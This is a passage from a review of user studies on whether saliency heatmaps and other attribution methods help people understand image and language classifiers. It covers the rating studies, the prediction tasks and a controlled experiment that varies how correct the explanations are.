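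Each student saw three maps for each of 20 pictures. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also compared maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one. The last two columns of the table show each network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy, clothing (FMNIST) | Accuracy, small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
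|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students often called the maps from ordinary training too noisy, and they praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object. The study shows that people with relevant training prefer maps like the blurred network's and find them easier to read.

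The ratings don't show that the students understood any of the networks. The two networks they trusted more made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the one they trusted least. But those two were also much harder to fool, classifying about 54 per cent of altered photographs correctly, compared with 5 per cent for the ordinary network. The students knew neither fact, so their trust probably depended on how the maps looked. On the clothing pictures, a deletion test gave the three sets of maps nearly the same faithfulness scores (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23).

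The three sets of maps also come from three different networks. The study therefore can't show that a cleaner map of the same network would increase people's trust, or that the increase would be justified.

### Answering from the picture

Many studies use photographs of everyday things, and people can often answer questions about these without any explanation. If a network labels a picture "lorikeet", anyone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can tell whether the label is right. They can do this even when the heatmap is useless, so a good heatmap may not improve their answers.

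In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the network's label and confidence, a definition of the label and three typical examples. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a masking method that searches for the pixels that best support the class. Others saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the network. Another group saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

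| Extra help | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of animals and objects, the map that ignored the network was about as useful as the two attributions, and the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant. Similar pictures worked better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, which most people know less about, participants did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or similar pictures than with no help.

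These pictures were unusually hard. A third were ordinary pictures that the network got wrong, and another third had been altered by the researchers to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary pictures, with the network's right and wrong answers in their usual proportions, and these results were more favourable to heatmaps. On ImageNet, participants with heatmaps judged up to 88.8 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 84.8 per cent for participants who saw only the network's confidence. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence reached 80.8 per cent.

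This improvement also occurred with the heatmaps of eye-catching objects, so it may have come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from information about the network. For dog breeds, participants did worse than the simple rule, at about 76 per cent compared with 81 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that common automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how much the maps helped people. The scores measured how well a map overlapped with a box that people had drawn around the object. Because this tests agreement with human annotation, the finding is not evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to users, although people sometimes cite it as such.

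### Predicting a network's answers

Colin and colleagues did test faithfulness metrics, in a study of 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first studied pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for new pictures without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps meant that nobody could read the answer off the explanation, so participants had to have learned something general about the network. The researchers never showed the true labels. They measured the benefit of a method as

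utility = (accuracy after training with heatmaps) / (accuracy after training without them)

The study had three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it classified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the network had misclassified. The table gives the average accuracy over three rounds of training and testing. The control map marked eye-catching areas without using the network.

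| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |

Heatmaps clearly helped in the first task. Participants who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82 per cent of the network's answers, a utility of 1.34. They only had to learn that the background mattered, which a coarse map shows well. All six methods also helped in the leaf task. None helped in the ImageNet task, perhaps because knowing which region mattered doesn't explain why a network confused two classes.

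Comparing SmoothGrad with the plain gradient in the table tests visual clarity more fairly than the ratings do, because both methods describe the same network. SmoothGrad's smoother maps raised accuracy from 66 to 74 per cent for huskies and wolves and made no difference for leaves, while accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower with them. Each group had only about 30 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

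Colin and colleagues concluded that none of the faithfulness metrics predicted when a method would help. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell what it showed, predicted failures better. But the study couldn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods' maps also look very different. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the methods in such studies often differed little in faithfulness, so any effect on people would have been hard to detect.

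Later work, which Baer and colleagues review, has not settled the question. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on ImageNet and found that ratings, tests of understanding and automatic metrics disagreed about which was best. Morrison and colleagues found that deliberately wrong explanations made participants, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect written explanations of architectural styles harmed people's performance even after the AI's help had ended. Both of these last studies compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, whereas real attributions are often partly right. They also measured how well people did the task with the AI, so the harm could have come from misplaced trust rather than a poorer understanding of the model.

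### An experiment with controlled errors

Baer and colleagues wanted to vary only the correctness of a heatmap, in a task where people could not rely on prior knowledge. They showed line graphs to 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each graph A or B.

Each line had 200 points and consisted mostly of a random walk, a series of small random steps. The software added a 30-point peak for class A or a 30-point valley for class B at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily tell which one determined the class. A heatmap over the graph highlighted the relevant region but did not show the class, so participants still had to look at the line there and work out the rule.

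The software labelled every graph by applying the rule rather than running a real AI, so the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They made the heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true region by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each participant saw maps at only one level of correctness. Noise and smoothing made the maps look like real attributions, equally so at every level.

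Participants had 20 training trials, in which they saw the AI's answer after each prediction. They then had 20 test trials with heatmaps but no answers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 | 59% |
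| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 | – |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 | 40% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 | 37% |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with maps at 70 per cent overlap than with fully correct maps (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent overlap. The experiment gives good evidence that the correctness of a map can matter to users.

The result for 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, with an interval from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20 trials, would matter. The data did not establish a drop, but they did not rule out one of that size either. Real attribution methods could plausibly differ by this much, so an important practical question remains open.

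Accuracy hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent overlap, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points. They suggest a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which more errors make little difference. However, participants in the 70 per cent group were only about 4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts from 100 to 85 per cent overlap (6.6 points) and from 85 to 70 per cent (8.1 points). A steady decline that stops when people are guessing would also fit these results.

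Fully correct maps did not help everyone. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct maps thus reduced the number of people who worked out what to do, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who had predicted well with fully correct maps, only 12 described local peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to link certain shapes with certain answers without forming a clear idea of the rule, or they may have found it hard to put into words. Across all four groups, another 23 people wrote only about the heatmap, for example that the AI focused on the "hot areas". They may have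 had trouble with the format itself.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. About 40 per cent of participants in the two lowest groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although they predicted its answers little better than chance. The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct maps, but most were close to zero with less correct ones. High ratings like those in Bhusal and colleagues' study may therefore be least informative about understanding when the explanation is wrong, which is when users most need to notice a problem.

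Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without one. It also can't show whether the shifted maps misled people or just gave them too little information. Real attributions contain other kinds of errors, such as high scores scattered over the whole input, and people may cope with those better or worse. Because the simulated AI was always right, a correct map also showed people where to look to do the task, which isn't true for a network that relies on a watermark.

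### Tasks and formats that benefit

Heatmaps seem most useful when the answer to a question is a place in the input, as with the background behind the huskies and wolves. Other questions may call for a different format. In a study of whole-model explanations, Tan and colleagues showed 50 people trained in machine learning or a related field different explanations of a model that predicts demand for rental bikes. Some saw a separate curve for each of five features, and others saw a decision tree four splits deep.

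With the curves, 45 per cent of participants ranked all five features correctly, and 33 per cent noticed an error in the data that had swapped the demand for spring and winter. With the tree, nobody ranked them all correctly and 8 per cent noticed the error. But when participants used smaller explanations, with only two features, to work out how a rise in temperature would change the prediction, everyone with a tree got it right, compared with 14 per cent of those with curves. Each of these smaller groups had only about seven people, but the gap is large. Participants could compare features and spot oddities more easily when each feature had its own display, but a short set of rules made it easier to calculate the effect of a change.

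A heatmap's meaning can also be unclear because the map doesn't show which question it answers, and a user who has the wrong question in mind will misread even an accurate map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a map that highlights a husky's fur. The texture may explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" without explaining why it chose a dog over a cat.

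One remedy is to label the highlighted parts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) divides a heatmap into named visual concepts, such as "yellow beak". Fifty-eight participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two earlier concept-based methods and 20 per cent for guessing. People could therefore recognise what the method had highlighted. But the study didn't include ordinary heatmaps or ask anyone to predict the network's answers, so it remains unclear whether the labels improve understanding.

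### Experts and language models

Expertise can mean knowledge of machine learning or knowledge of the subject. Nguyen and colleagues also ran their test with 11 AI experts, who found similar training pictures significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. The students who rated smoothed maps and the people who used Tan and colleagues' curves had technical training too. A doctor who reads scans knows the subject but may not know machine learning. Baer and colleagues note that expertise could either make up for an incorrect explanation or make its effects worse. Morrison and colleagues' finding that wrong explanations did less harm to bird experts supports the first possibility, but students' ratings and a test on dog breeds can't show how clinicians would respond to a misleading heatmap.

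For language models, the choice of features seems to affect how useful people find an attribution. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words before it estimates a Shapley value for each group. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right part of the text. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the new scores showed that the model had responded to the relevant facts, and the explanation did better on a deletion test.

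Ten people used the tool to make explanations and rated how much it helped them understand the model. The four beginners gave it 6.3 out of 7 on average and the six people with machine-learning experience gave it 5.8, although the beginners found it harder to use. Four other experts compared these explanations with those of two automatic methods and chose the human-made ones 64 per cent of the time. The groups were very small, and Boyle and colleagues measured only opinions. As with the smoothed heatmaps, the experts may have preferred the human-made explanations because they were easier to read, rather than because they improved understanding. Redwood Research's experiment provides stronger evidence of a practical benefit, because it measured how quickly contractors found a classifier's mistakes.
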